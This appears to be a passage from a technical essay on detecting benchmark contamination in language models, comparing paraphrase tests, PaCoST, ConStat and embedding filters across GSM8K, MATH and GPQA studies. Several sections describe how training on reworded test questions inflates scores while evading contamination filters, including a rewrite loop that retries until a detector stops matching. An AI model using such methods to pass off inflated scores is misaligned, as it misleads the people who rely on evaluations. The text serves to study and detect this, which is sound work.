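Extra rewordings of each question help less than extra questions would. Three rewordings of GSM8K give 3,957 results, but a model that misunderstands one version of a problem is likely to misunderstand the others, so the results are not independent. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, Miller reports a standard error of 0.86 points when the 2,500 versions are treated as separate questions, and 1.62 points when the versions of each problem are grouped to account for this dependence.

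Researchers can handle this by resampling whole questions with all their versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. The equivalent in a paraphrase test would be to run the original questions twice.

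### Changes that cancel out

The average gap can be zero even when rewording has large effects on individual questions. If rewording lowers a model's chance of solving half the questions by 20 points, because it had memorised them, and raises its chance on the other half by 20 points, because the new wording is clearer, the effects cancel out in the average. McNemar's test would probably show no significant difference either, since losses and gains would be about equal.

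Hou and colleagues make this argument about a related comparison. Some methods try to suppress memorised answers while a contaminated model is writing, and researchers judge them by how close the model's average score comes to a clean model's. For each question, let Δ be the treated model's probability of solving it minus the clean model's. Adding up the positive values of Δ and dividing by the number of questions gives Δ⁺, and doing the same with the sizes of the negative values gives Δ⁻. Then

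*gap between the averages = |Δ⁺ − Δ⁻|*

*average gap per question = Δ⁺ + Δ⁻*

The first measure is zero whenever the two parts are equal, but the second is zero only if the models have the same chance of success on every question.

One such method, LNE-blocking, was tested on Llama 2 after a deliberate leak of GSM8K. With the method applied, Δ⁺ was 0.104 and Δ⁻ was 0.084. The method removed nearly all of the gap between the averages, which fell from 32.4 points to 2.1, but only about half of the average gap per question, which fell from 37.9 points to 18.8.

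The same calculation works for original and reworded questions, but random variation makes the per-question gap look larger than it is. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, two attempts give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is one half. When Hou and colleagues ran the clean Llama 2 twice on the same GSM8K questions, with one answer per question each time, the results differed on 19% of questions. In the worked example, 100 losses and 100 gains would be changes on 15% of questions, which is less than the 19% that differed between the two Llama 2 runs without any rewording.

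Estimating each probability from 50 answers reduced the average difference between the two runs to 4.1 points. To detect changes that cancel out, researchers therefore need many answers per question and a second run on the original wording to show how much variation to expect. Even then, they will not know whether memorisation caused the losses. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often solve a paraphrase after failing the original, so ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

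### PaCoST: comparing confidence

*PaCoST* (Paired Confidence Significance Testing; Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) tests for contamination by comparing how confident a model is in its answers to the two wordings.

First, Llama-2-Chat-7B rewords each question, with instructions to keep its meaning and numbers. The tested model then answers both versions. Next, the researchers give the model each question together with its own answer, and ask it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is its confidence. If this is 0.92 for the original and 0.85 for the rewording, the difference *d* is 0.07. Over *n* questions with an average difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is

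*t = d̄ / (s / √n)*

The test is one-sided, so only higher confidence on the originals counts as evidence. If p is below 0.05, the method labels the benchmark as contaminated for that model.

Asking about the model's own answer was important, because a simpler version that asked about the correct answer from the key failed to detect a deliberate leak in Llama 2. The team suggests that the contaminated model recognised the correct answer in either wording. The probability the model gives its answer cannot replace the yes-or-no question, because after the leak Llama 2 gave its chosen option a probability close to 1 whether or not that option was correct.

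For the controlled leaks, the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict only the answers to 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Another 400 questions from the test served as a control.

| Model | p, 1,000 leaked questions | p, 400 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after the leak | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral after the leak | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
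| Llama 2 before the leak | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral before the leak | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The method was right in all eight cases, and it still detected both leaks with a sample of 100 leaked questions. But the p-value is a poor measure of how serious a leak is. When the team repeated the test on the contaminated Llama 2 with five random seeds, p ranged from 0.00000004 to 0.01.

Two people checked 100 rewordings from each set and accepted 89% and 91% of them. The rest had changed the meaning or copied the original. Using Mistral instead of Llama as the paraphraser did not change any verdict for Llama 2, but the p-value rose to 0.002 for the leaked questions and fell from 0.92 to 0.23 for the control questions. The choice of paraphraser can therefore shift the p-value considerably, and this comparison covers only two paraphrasers of similar size.

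PaCoST assumes that a clean model is, on average, equally confident about both wordings, but its own results suggest otherwise. If the assumption held, p-values for a clean model should fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For Llama 2 before the leak, repeats with different seeds gave ten p-values, all between 0.73 and 0.99. These p-values are not independent, but they suggest that the model was slightly more confident about the reworded questions. Such a bias makes a leak harder to detect, while the opposite bias would often make a model test positive without a leak.

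A large sample makes this problem worse, because *t* grows with the square root of *n*. Suppose a clean model's confidence is half a percentage point higher on the originals, with a standard deviation of ten points. On 400 questions, p would be 0.16. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, it would be 0.035, although the bias is the same.

The team also tested ten released models, including members of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families, on six benchmarks, which did not include GSM8K or MATH. The team did not disclose which result belonged to which model. Of the 60 results, 24 had p below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Zhang, Lin and Wan conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are "suspected contaminated more or less".

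The 0.05 threshold applied to each result separately. Dividing it by 60, a strict correction for the number of tests, would leave seven significant results across five of the ten models. So chance can't explain the whole pattern, but bias in the rewordings might explain part of it.

*MMBench-Live* (2026) shows that a positive result can be hard to interpret. It describes a regularly refreshed version of MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images. PaCoST gave significant results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both the old and the refreshed questions, though the effect was weaker on the refreshed ones. If the model had never seen the refreshed questions, something other than a leak must have raised its confidence on them. A difference between an old and a new set is therefore better evidence of a leak than a significant result on the old set alone.

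### ConStat: using other models to correct for difficulty

*ConStat*, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, calculates a model's expected score from the results of other models, so it does not require the two sets of questions to be equally hard.

The team ran 20 reference models from developers such as Meta, Microsoft and Google on both sets and added an imaginary model that guesses at random. They ranked the scores on each set and matched them by rank, so that the tenth-highest score on one set went with the tenth-highest on the other. A smooth curve through these pairs converts a score on the comparison set into an expected score on the original. If *H* is the curve,

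*excess = score on the original − H(score on the comparison set)*

In the team's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, so the excess is 35 points. To get a p-value, the team repeatedly drew random samples of both the questions and the reference models and recalculated the excess each time.

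The correction matters most when rewording makes the questions harder for every model, as may have happened with the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K. Without it, each model's drop could appear significant. With similar models as references, the curve would account for the shared loss, and the test would flag only a model whose score fell clearly more than the others'. In *ConStat*'s simulations with a clean model, directly comparing averages produced many false positives when the original questions were easier, while the corrected test did not.

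### Wording, items or benchmark

*ConStat* repeats this calculation with three kinds of comparison set. GPT-4 Turbo's rewordings of the benchmark show whether a high score depends on the exact wording. About 1,000 new questions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the benchmark's style, show whether the score depends on the particular questions in the benchmark. A different benchmark for the same skill shows whether it depends on the benchmark as a whole. For GSM8K, *ConStat* used MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

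The team tested the method by training Llama-2-7B chat and Phi-2 on half of GSM8K, using either the original text or rewordings. The "true excess" in the table is a model's score on the leaked half minus its score on the other half. The last two columns are ConStat's estimates from the reworded questions and the new questions.

| Model and training | Score on leaked half (%) | True excess (points) | Excess over reworded questions (points) | Excess over new questions (points) |
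|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original text, five passes | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, original text, one pass | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, rewordings, five passes | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2, original text, five passes | 79.5 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, original text, one pass | 55.4 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| Phi-2, rewordings, five passes | 69.2 | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

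The estimates from new questions are close to the true excess, though usually a little too high. Those from reworded questions are much lower. Among the GSM8K models where rewording did detect a leak, the excess over new questions was on average 2.28 times the excess over reworded ones, so more than half of the inflation carried over to the reworded questions. For the models trained on rewordings, the comparison with reworded questions showed no excess, although the leak had inflated Llama 2's score by 50 points.

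The reworded comparison can also miss a small leak of the original text. After one pass, Phi-2's excess over reworded questions was 3.9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.07). The 95% lower bounds on these GSM8K estimates are typically about 3.5 points below the estimates, so the test is unlikely to detect a smaller excess.

### What ConStat found for GSM8K

None of the reference models depended significantly on the exact wording of GSM8K. Llama-3-8B came closest, scoring 5.2 points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones (p = 0.012). That would pass the usual threshold in a single test, but the team tested about 20 models, and the gap was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. The model's result in Xu and colleagues' text-prediction test is also consistent with the gap being due to chance.

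Mistral-7B had an excess of 8.3 points over the new questions (p = 0.0015) and −0.9 points over the reworded ones. Its GSM8K score seems too high for its ability, but not because of the exact wording. Training on rewordings or very similar problems could cause this. GPT-4 Turbo's new questions may also happen to suit Mistral less well than the other models.

The comparison with MathQA is much harder to interpret, because the team's setup lets a model write out its reasoning on GSM8K but makes it answer MathQA with a single letter. The team suspects that this puts small models trained to reason step by step at a disadvantage on MathQA, and Phi-2's excess over MathQA was 39 points. InternLM2-7B's excess of 19 points over MathQA is therefore weak evidence that it had memorised GSM8K, although the excess seemed to support the text-prediction results for that model. Its excess was −2.1 points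 over reworded questions and 3.2 over new ones, and neither was significant.

A significant excess can also come from a scoring problem. The chat version of Qwen1.5-4B had an excess of 5.4 points over new questions (p < 0.0001), but it solved only 6.5% of GSM8K, while the smaller 1.8B version solved 31%. The 4B model probably wasn't giving its answers in the expected format, in which case its excess is weak evidence of memorisation.

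ConStat also depends on its reference models. If most of them had memorised GSM8K to a similar degree, their inflated scores would shape the curve, and another model with the same inflation would show no excess. To check for this, the team tested each reference model against the others, and removed Mistral-7B as a result. This check can find one unusual model, but not memorisation that they all share.

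A model can have an excess without having trained on any of the questions. Three models at the top of a public leaderboard in May 2024 each had an excess of about seven points over new GSM8K questions but no significant excess over reworded ones. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, many made by merging others and keeping the combinations that scored best. *ConStat* suggests that this selection may have inflated the three models' scores, because models reach the top partly by happening to do well on those particular questions.

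## When the model was trained on reworded questions

If a model was trained on paraphrases of the test questions but not on the originals, both the original questions and the test's own paraphrases are new wordings of problems it has already learned. The leak raises both scores by similar amounts, so the difference between them does not reveal it.

In *ConStat*, training Llama 2 on reworded questions inflated its GSM8K score by 50.4 points, but the estimated excess over the tester's reworded questions was −6.8 points. If both figures are right, the leak inflated the score on the tester's questions by about 57 points. A negative gap is plausible when the developer's paraphrases and the tester's come from similar language models. The two sets may share stock phrases, which would make the tester's paraphrases closer to the model's training data than the original questions are.

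### Llama 2 and a reworded GSM8K

The best-known demonstration is older than the paraphrase tests for GSM8K and MATH. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone could train a model on reworded test questions, pass the usual contamination checks and still get a very high score.

The rewordings came from a loop in which a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrites a test question and a contamination detector compares the result with the original. If the detector still finds a match, the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Under the general prompt, the model must not repeat more than ten words or 50 characters in a row, and should use new variable names in formulas.

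Their GSM8K example is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18 a day. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs, breakfast becomes "her morning meal" and "the remainder" becomes "the remaining eggs". The numbers and their order are the same, but the two versions never share more than four consecutive words (for example, "muffins for her friends").

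The team trained two sizes of Llama 2 on the reworded test questions and then scored them on the originals. For comparison, they also trained both sizes on the original test split.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training on reworded test questions (%) | After training on original test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |

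Training on the exact wording added another 13 points to the smaller model's score and 5 to the larger model's. The rest of their gains came from text that a search for the original questions would not have found.

The rises of 72 and 67 points are not a clean measure of inflation, because the models were tested with five worked examples in the prompt before training and none afterwards. Yang and colleagues also didn't keep half of the benchmark out of the training data to show how much the training had improved the models in general. *ConStat* measured its 50 points of inflation against such a half, so most of the rise that Yang and colleagues saw is probably tied to the particular questions.

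Training Llama 2 7B on MMLU test questions raised its score on the English originals even when the training questions were in Chinese. Its score on the originals was 45.3% before training. It rose to 91.1% when only the question text was in Chinese and the answer options stayed in English, and to 74.3% when the options were in Chinese too.

The study shows that training on reworded test questions can inflate a model's score. The team did not run a paraphrase test on these models, so the study does not show what gap this leaves between scores on the original and paraphrased questions. The team does point out a related problem with tests that check whether a model can finish a question from its opening words. A model that learned varied versions of the test questions will not complete the originals word for word.

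*Excess Separability* describes a similar limit in another test, which compares how well a model predicts a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. A model trained on the whole file should predict the published order better, but paraphrases scattered through the training data do not produce this difference.

### Why searches of the training data miss rewordings

The usual filters check for shared runs of text. GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's counted a shared run of 50 characters. The two versions of Janet's question share no run longer than four words or about 25 characters, so neither rule would flag the rewording.

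The main alternative is an embedding search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The search flags a pair of texts if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 pairs in which one question was a rewording of the other and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really are rewordings) with recall (the share of rewordings that the method flags):

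*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives each method's lowest score on Chinese translations of the questions.

| Method | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history | Chinese, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 |
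| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 |
| Language-model check | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The word search found nothing, as expected, because the prompt had told the paraphraser to avoid long runs of shared text. The embedding searches did much better than their reputation suggests, but not reliably. The multilingual model's F1 of 0.111 in US history means it found at most about 12% of the rewordings.

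Yang and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.5 for all three subjects, which is a problem because typical similarities differ between subjects. A threshold of 0.8 would suit abstract algebra but miss rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The test was also easy because it compared rewordings with random pairs of questions. A real training set for mathematics contains thousands of short problems about buying, sharing and selling things, and some of these may be as similar to the question about Janet's ducks as a true rewording is. The team did not run this comparison on GSM8K.

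Their own method, the *LLM decontaminator*, uses an embedding search only to shortlist the *k* training items most similar to each test question, so it needs no similarity threshold. GPT-4 then compares the question with each shortlisted item and answers "True" if the item might be a rewording and "False" if not. Comparing the 5,000 MATH test problems with every item in a training set of 262,000 would take 1.3 billion judgements, but a shortlist with *k* = 1 reduces this to 5,000.

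The check raised no false alarms in the MMLU comparison, so its F1 scores imply that it found about 89% to 94% of the English rewordings. In real use, it can also miss rewordings that the embedding search leaves off the shortlist, and a test on ready-made pairs cannot measure those misses.

### Rewordings already in public datasets

The team ran the check on public training sets and found reworded versions of 79 MATH test problems, or 1.6% of the test, in MATH's own training split. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count the positive three-digit numbers that are divisible by 11. A developer who follows the rules by training only on the training split will still train on reworded versions of some test problems.

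The check also flagged 769 test problems (15.4%) in MathInstruct, a collection of maths training data. However, the examples in the paper's appendix repeat the test problem word for word and add a request such as "Let's write a Python program to solve it." A word search would have caught these, so 769 is not a reliable count of hidden paraphrases.

In one GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. A training problem has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the ages are compared when she turns 30. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs count as contamination.

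Filters do not seem to have improved much since. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of competitive programming problems from Codeforces. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. Filters probably do better than this overall, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and these pairs were among those left. The researchers also counted training items that pose a more general version of the task, so a match is not necessarily a paraphrase.

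Their training experiments raise another problem for the paraphrase test. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on other texts with similar embeddings barely changed the score. Even when only about 4 in 10,000 training items were rewordings, scores on the unseen problems rose by 10 to 11 points.

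If a model's advantage extends to problems it never saw in any wording, it should also extend to paraphrases of those problems, leaving no gap between scores on the original and reworded versions. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, and the team did not train on GSM8K or MATH.

### The same questions leaked verbatim and reworded

Hou and colleagues ran a closer comparison on GSM8K, leaking the same test questions either verbatim or reworded. They first made three clean models by fine-tuning open models on 660 questions from the training split, mixed with 1,840 general examples. They then trained each clean model further on the same general examples plus 660 questions from the test split, in one of the two wordings. Both versions used GSM8K's published solutions word for word. They kept the other 659 test questions out of the training data.

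All the models answered the original questions. The team measured the deviation from the clean model by the size of Δ, the difference between the two models' chances of solving a question. Averaging these sizes directly would give too much weight to questions that the clean model almost never solves, so the team sorted the questions into 50 groups by the clean model's probability of success. They averaged within each group, then across the groups that contained any questions:

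*deviation = average over groups of (average |Δ| within the group)*

| Model | Verbatim leak | Reworded leak | Reworded as a share of verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.326 | 0.255 | 78% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.315 | 0.221 | 70% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.213 | 0.191 | 89% |

The reworded leak changed the models' results on the original questions 70% to 89% as much as the verbatim leak did. This fits the other evidence that most of a leak's effect survives rewording, but these figures count losses as well as gains, so they don't measure how much scores were inflated. For the verbatim leak in Llama 2, the total change of 0.326 consisted of 0.262 in gains and 0.064 in losses. The team did not publish this split for the reworded leak.

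The deviation would also not be zero without a leak, because it includes the 659 unleaked questions, and further training changes a model's answers to those too. If this general drift and sampling noise together accounted for 0.10 of each of Llama 2's results, the effect of the leak itself would be 0.155 for the reworded questions and 0.226 for the verbatim ones. The reworded leak would then have 69% of the verbatim leak's effect instead of 78%. Training a third model further on only the general examples would have shown how large the drift was.

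Because the solutions were not reworded, a model from this experiment has learned their exact text, and comparing the perplexity of original and reworded solutions could still reveal the leak. Comparing accuracy on the two wordings of the questions probably would not reveal it. If the developer had reworded the solutions too, the perplexity test would have lost most of its signal.

LNE-blocking, a method for suppressing memorised answers, had a similar problem. It estimates how strongly a model has memorised each question and adjusts its intervention to match. It brought all three models slightly closer to their clean versions when they had been trained on the verbatim questions, but moved all three further away when they had been trained on reworded ones (for Llama 2, the gap grew from 0.255 to 0.305). Hou and colleagues suggest that memorisation is harder to estimate when the test question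 differs from the one in the training data.

Their own method, RailCap, records the answer that the model writes when it always takes the most likely token, rather than looking for memorised questions. When a sampled answer repeats four tokens in a row from the recorded answer, RailCap lowers the score of the next recorded token to the second-highest score. This reduced the deviation by about 0.05 in each model trained on the reworded questions, leaving most of it in place.

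A test that changes more than the wording of the questions may work better. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports experiments on models that answer questions about images. Training on paraphrased benchmark questions raised the models' scores on the originals, and a test that altered the content of the questions still detected this training.

### Rewording the training split

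Many developers openly train on paraphrased benchmark questions, which is within the rules because they paraphrase only the training split. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to turn GSM8K's 7,473 training questions into 80,000 reworded ones, and MATH's 7,500 into 50,000.

To filter out faulty rewordings, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve each new question and kept it only if the answer matched the original's. GPT-3.5 solved 76.3% of the rewordings and 80.7% of the original training questions. They take the similar scores as a sign that the rewordings are good. The 4.4-point difference is also a paraphrase gap, and it could come from faulty rewordings, harder phrasing or GPT-3.5's familiarity with the training questions.

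They added new worked solutions to the original questions, and backward versions of the questions. In one original problem, James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, for a total of $110. The backward version replaces the 5 with *x*, gives the total and asks for *x*. The full collection has 395,000 items.

Training on MetaMathQA raised Llama 2 7B from 14.6% to 66.5% on GSM8K's test split, and from 2.5% to 19.8% on MATH's. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the same model rose from 14.6% to 86.7% on GSM8K. A rise of 50 points after training on paraphrases is therefore not evidence of cheating by itself, because the paraphrases could come from either the training split or the test split, and the score alone can't be used to tell which.

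A model trained only on rewordings of MATH's training problems may still see reworded test questions, because 79 of the training problems already paraphrase test problems. The filter in *MetaMath* would not remove rewordings of these 79, since it only checks that the answer is correct.

### How GPQA got into Soofi S

In 2026, a German consortium set out to use the same permitted technique but included test questions by mistake. Its model, Soofi S, is open, covers German and English, and has about 30 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of the training data called QA-base, which was meant to hold paraphrased training splits from 25 benchmarks in both languages. QA-base contained about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the data assembled for a late phase of training.

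In July 2026, soon after the release, the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch found a lightly reworded copy of the GPQA Diamond test set in the training mixture. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Diamond is a selection of 198 of them.

The consortium confirmed the leak in a new version of its technical report. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) attributes it to a misleading label. GPQA has no training split, but all its questions on Hugging Face are labelled "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it sent the test questions to be paraphrased and translated into German. An audit found the same problem with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

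Nobody noticed the reworded questions during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, and its scores on other tests were rising too.

It is hard to say how much of the final score came from the leak. Soofi S finished 9.6 points, or 19 questions, ahead on GPQA of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. Droste and colleagues credited the lead mainly to reasoning-heavy data in the late phase of training, but that phase also contained the leaked questions. The two models were level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (51.4% and 51.6%), which makes the GPQA lead look suspicious. But Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of competition-style maths problems, so its reasoning may really have been better.

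A paraphrase test might not show whether the leak affected the model's score. The leaked wording was close to the original, so a heavy rewrite could still produce a gap between scores on the original and reworded questions. But the lack of a gap would not be evidence that the leak was harmless.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, corrected the dataset and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. The models' ranking stayed the same. Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a project member, argued that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the error only in published data. That seems right for this case, since the scores themselves had not looked suspicious. The consortium also cites a separate evaluation on withheld questions that confirmed its results, although Ellamind, the company that ran it, is a consortium member.

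The consortium now screens its training data for runs of words shared with test questions instead of relying on labels. This should prevent the same mistake if the consortium screens the data before paraphrasing it. Screening the finished paraphrases could miss most of the reworded test questions, as the ten-word search did on MMLU.

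## Gaps that appear without any leak

A model can score lower on reworded questions even if it never saw the originals in training. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) reports a slightly smaller drop in accuracy on MMLU, from 82% to 64% after paraphrasing, and treats it as a sign of strong contamination. Drops on maths problems are usually smaller than the one on HellaSwag, but so are the gaps that researchers try to interpret.

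### Answers that change in both directions

Faghih and colleagues studied this sensitivity to wording on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of factual questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, giving it a different suggestion in each request, such as reordering the clauses or using a casual tone. About eight paraphrases per GSM8K question remained after filtering. For each question, they compared a model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the wordings.

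Their published rates for GSM8K convert to these counts:

| Model | Questions | Right originally, wrong in most wordings | Wrong originally, right in most wordings | Results changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 970 | 17 | 13 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 979 | 20 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 970 | 29 | 11 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 929 | 52 | 66 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 870 | 74 | 45 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 938 | 94 | 72 | 17.7 |

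The weaker models' results changed far more often than their average scores suggest. GPT-3.5's score moved by only 1.5 points, but its result changed on one question in eight. Reasoning at length before answering makes such changes less common. With it, Qwen3-32B's result changed on three MATH-500 questions instead of nine.

GPT-4.1 solved at least one paraphrase for 48% of the GSM8K questions it had failed, and GPT-3.5 did so for 74%. Faghih and colleagues argue from these gains that memorisation alone cannot explain benchmark results.

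That argument seems right but is easy to overstate. With about eight paraphrases per question, a model has many chances to solve at least one. The percentages can also mislead because they have different bases. GPT-4.1 lost more answers (17) than it gained (13), even though it recovered 22% of its 58 failures and lost only 2% of its 912 successes.

A model can do better on some questions after rewording and still have memorised others. Suppose rewording makes a clean model fail 40 questions it had answered correctly and solve 40 it had got wrong. A copy of that model trained on leaked questions has memorised the answers to another 30, which it can't solve in any other wording. It will lose 70 answers and gain 40, with 30 of the losses caused by the leak. The evidence for memorisation therefore depends on how far the losses exceed the gains, and whether anything else could explain the excess.

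By this standard, GPT-4.1's excess of four questions is negligible. The excesses of 18 for Qwen3-32B and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini are too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.004 and 0.006 with the simple McNemar formula). A majority vote should also correct some of a model's occasional mistakes, which makes a net loss more surprising. But faulty paraphrases could produce the same excess, and one of the team's checks suggests they produced part of it.

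In that check, the team kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted as equivalent to the original. This reduced the average number per question from 8.4 to 7.3. The change in accuracy from the original to the majority result became more favourable for all 13 models, moving on average from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.5. (The starting values here differ somewhat from those in the main results, so the movement is more informative than the levels.)

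The stricter check also reduced the share of changed results from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faghih and colleagues say the check left their conclusions unchanged. That holds for the weaker models, but for the two GPT-4.1 models, a third to a half of the apparent instability seems to have come from paraphrases that GPT-5 rejected.

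### How far the solve rate of one problem can move

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, sampled 40 answers to each GSM8K problem from GPT-3.5 and calculated the solve rate, the share of answers that were correct. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased each problem and answered the new version 40 times. For one problem, the solve rate rose from 5% to 100%. Of the paraphrases, 11.7% raised the solve rate by more than 25 percentage points and 13% lowered it by more than 25.

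Sampling noise explains little of this. Even for a problem the model solves half the time, there is less than a 3% chance that two sets of 40 answers would differ by more than 25 percentage points. The near balance between large rises and large falls also suggests memorisation was not the main cause, because memorisation should produce mostly falls. GPT-3.5 may still have memorised some of the problems, since a modest number of extra falls would be hard to notice among so many changes.

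Stronger models are not always more consistent across different wordings of a problem. With the same paraphrasing method for both models, the standard deviation in solve rates across wordings on GSM8K was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. On the harder MATH problems, it was 16 for GPT-3.5 and 17 for GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether mixing wordings could help. For each problem, they divided 40 answers equally among one, two, four or eight paraphrases and took the most common answer. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on 300 problems from each benchmark.

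| Wordings used | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.3 | 59.0 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 55.0 |
| Two paraphrases | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| Four paraphrases | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3 | 59.5 |

With one paraphrase per problem, GPT-3.5 has a gap of about four points on each benchmark, which could be mistaken for memorisation. With eight, the same model has no gap on MATH and scores three points higher on the paraphrases on GSM8K. Three hundred problems are too few to be sure of any one of these differences, but two other sets of maths questions showed the same pattern. The team's explanation is that a model's answers vary more under a bad wording than under a good one, so the good wordings tend to win the vote.

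It is hard to tell in advance which wordings will help. The team gave GPT-3.5 eight examples of paraphrases that had raised solve rates and asked it to write more like them. With one new paraphrase per problem, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.9%, well above the 72.2% from ordinary paraphrases, but on MATH it was 54.0%, slightly below the 55.0% from ordinary ones.

### The kind of rewording matters

Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, divided rewordings into twelve types and had GPT-4.1-mini write one of each for 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B then solved every version three times. These are its average scores for five of the wordings in three subjects:

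| Wording | Algebra (%) | Geometry (%) | Prealgebra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 21.1 | 37.4 |
| Sentences reordered | 42.2 | 18.7 | 35.4 |
| Objects replaced | 35.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Retold as a metaphor | 19.9 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Broken into steps | 46.2 | 30.9 | 36.6 |

On algebra, the gap between original and reworded problems ranges from −3 to +23 points, although the model and the original problems are the same in every row. A heavier rewrite may also break up more of a memorised text, so these results do not rule out memorisation. But the metaphorical rewrites, one of which turns a question about diluting acid into a story about a pot of spicy soup, plainly also make the problems harder.

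Rewording can also raise one model's accuracy while lowering another's. Han and colleagues gave five models a single reworded version of each MATH problem in place of the original. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 42.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 77.2% to 73.2% and GPT-4o's from 67.1% to 64.7%. The team had chosen the types of rewording on which Llama-3.1-8B did best, which partly explains its gain.

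Other tests suggest that Qwen2.5 models had seen MATH test items, but Qwen2.5-72B's drop is weak evidence of this because such gaps can change sign between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.9 points on the reworded versions and GPT-4o gained 3.5.

### When the rewrite changes the task

Some rewrites ask a different question. One is the sample MATH rewording that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 to imitate, which turns a given fact, that these equations have a solution with *x* = 2, into something to check:

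*3x + y = a*

*2x + 5y = 2a*

Putting *x* = 2 into the first equation gives *y* = *a* − 6. The second then becomes 4 + 5(*a* − 6) = 2*a*, so *a* = 26/3.

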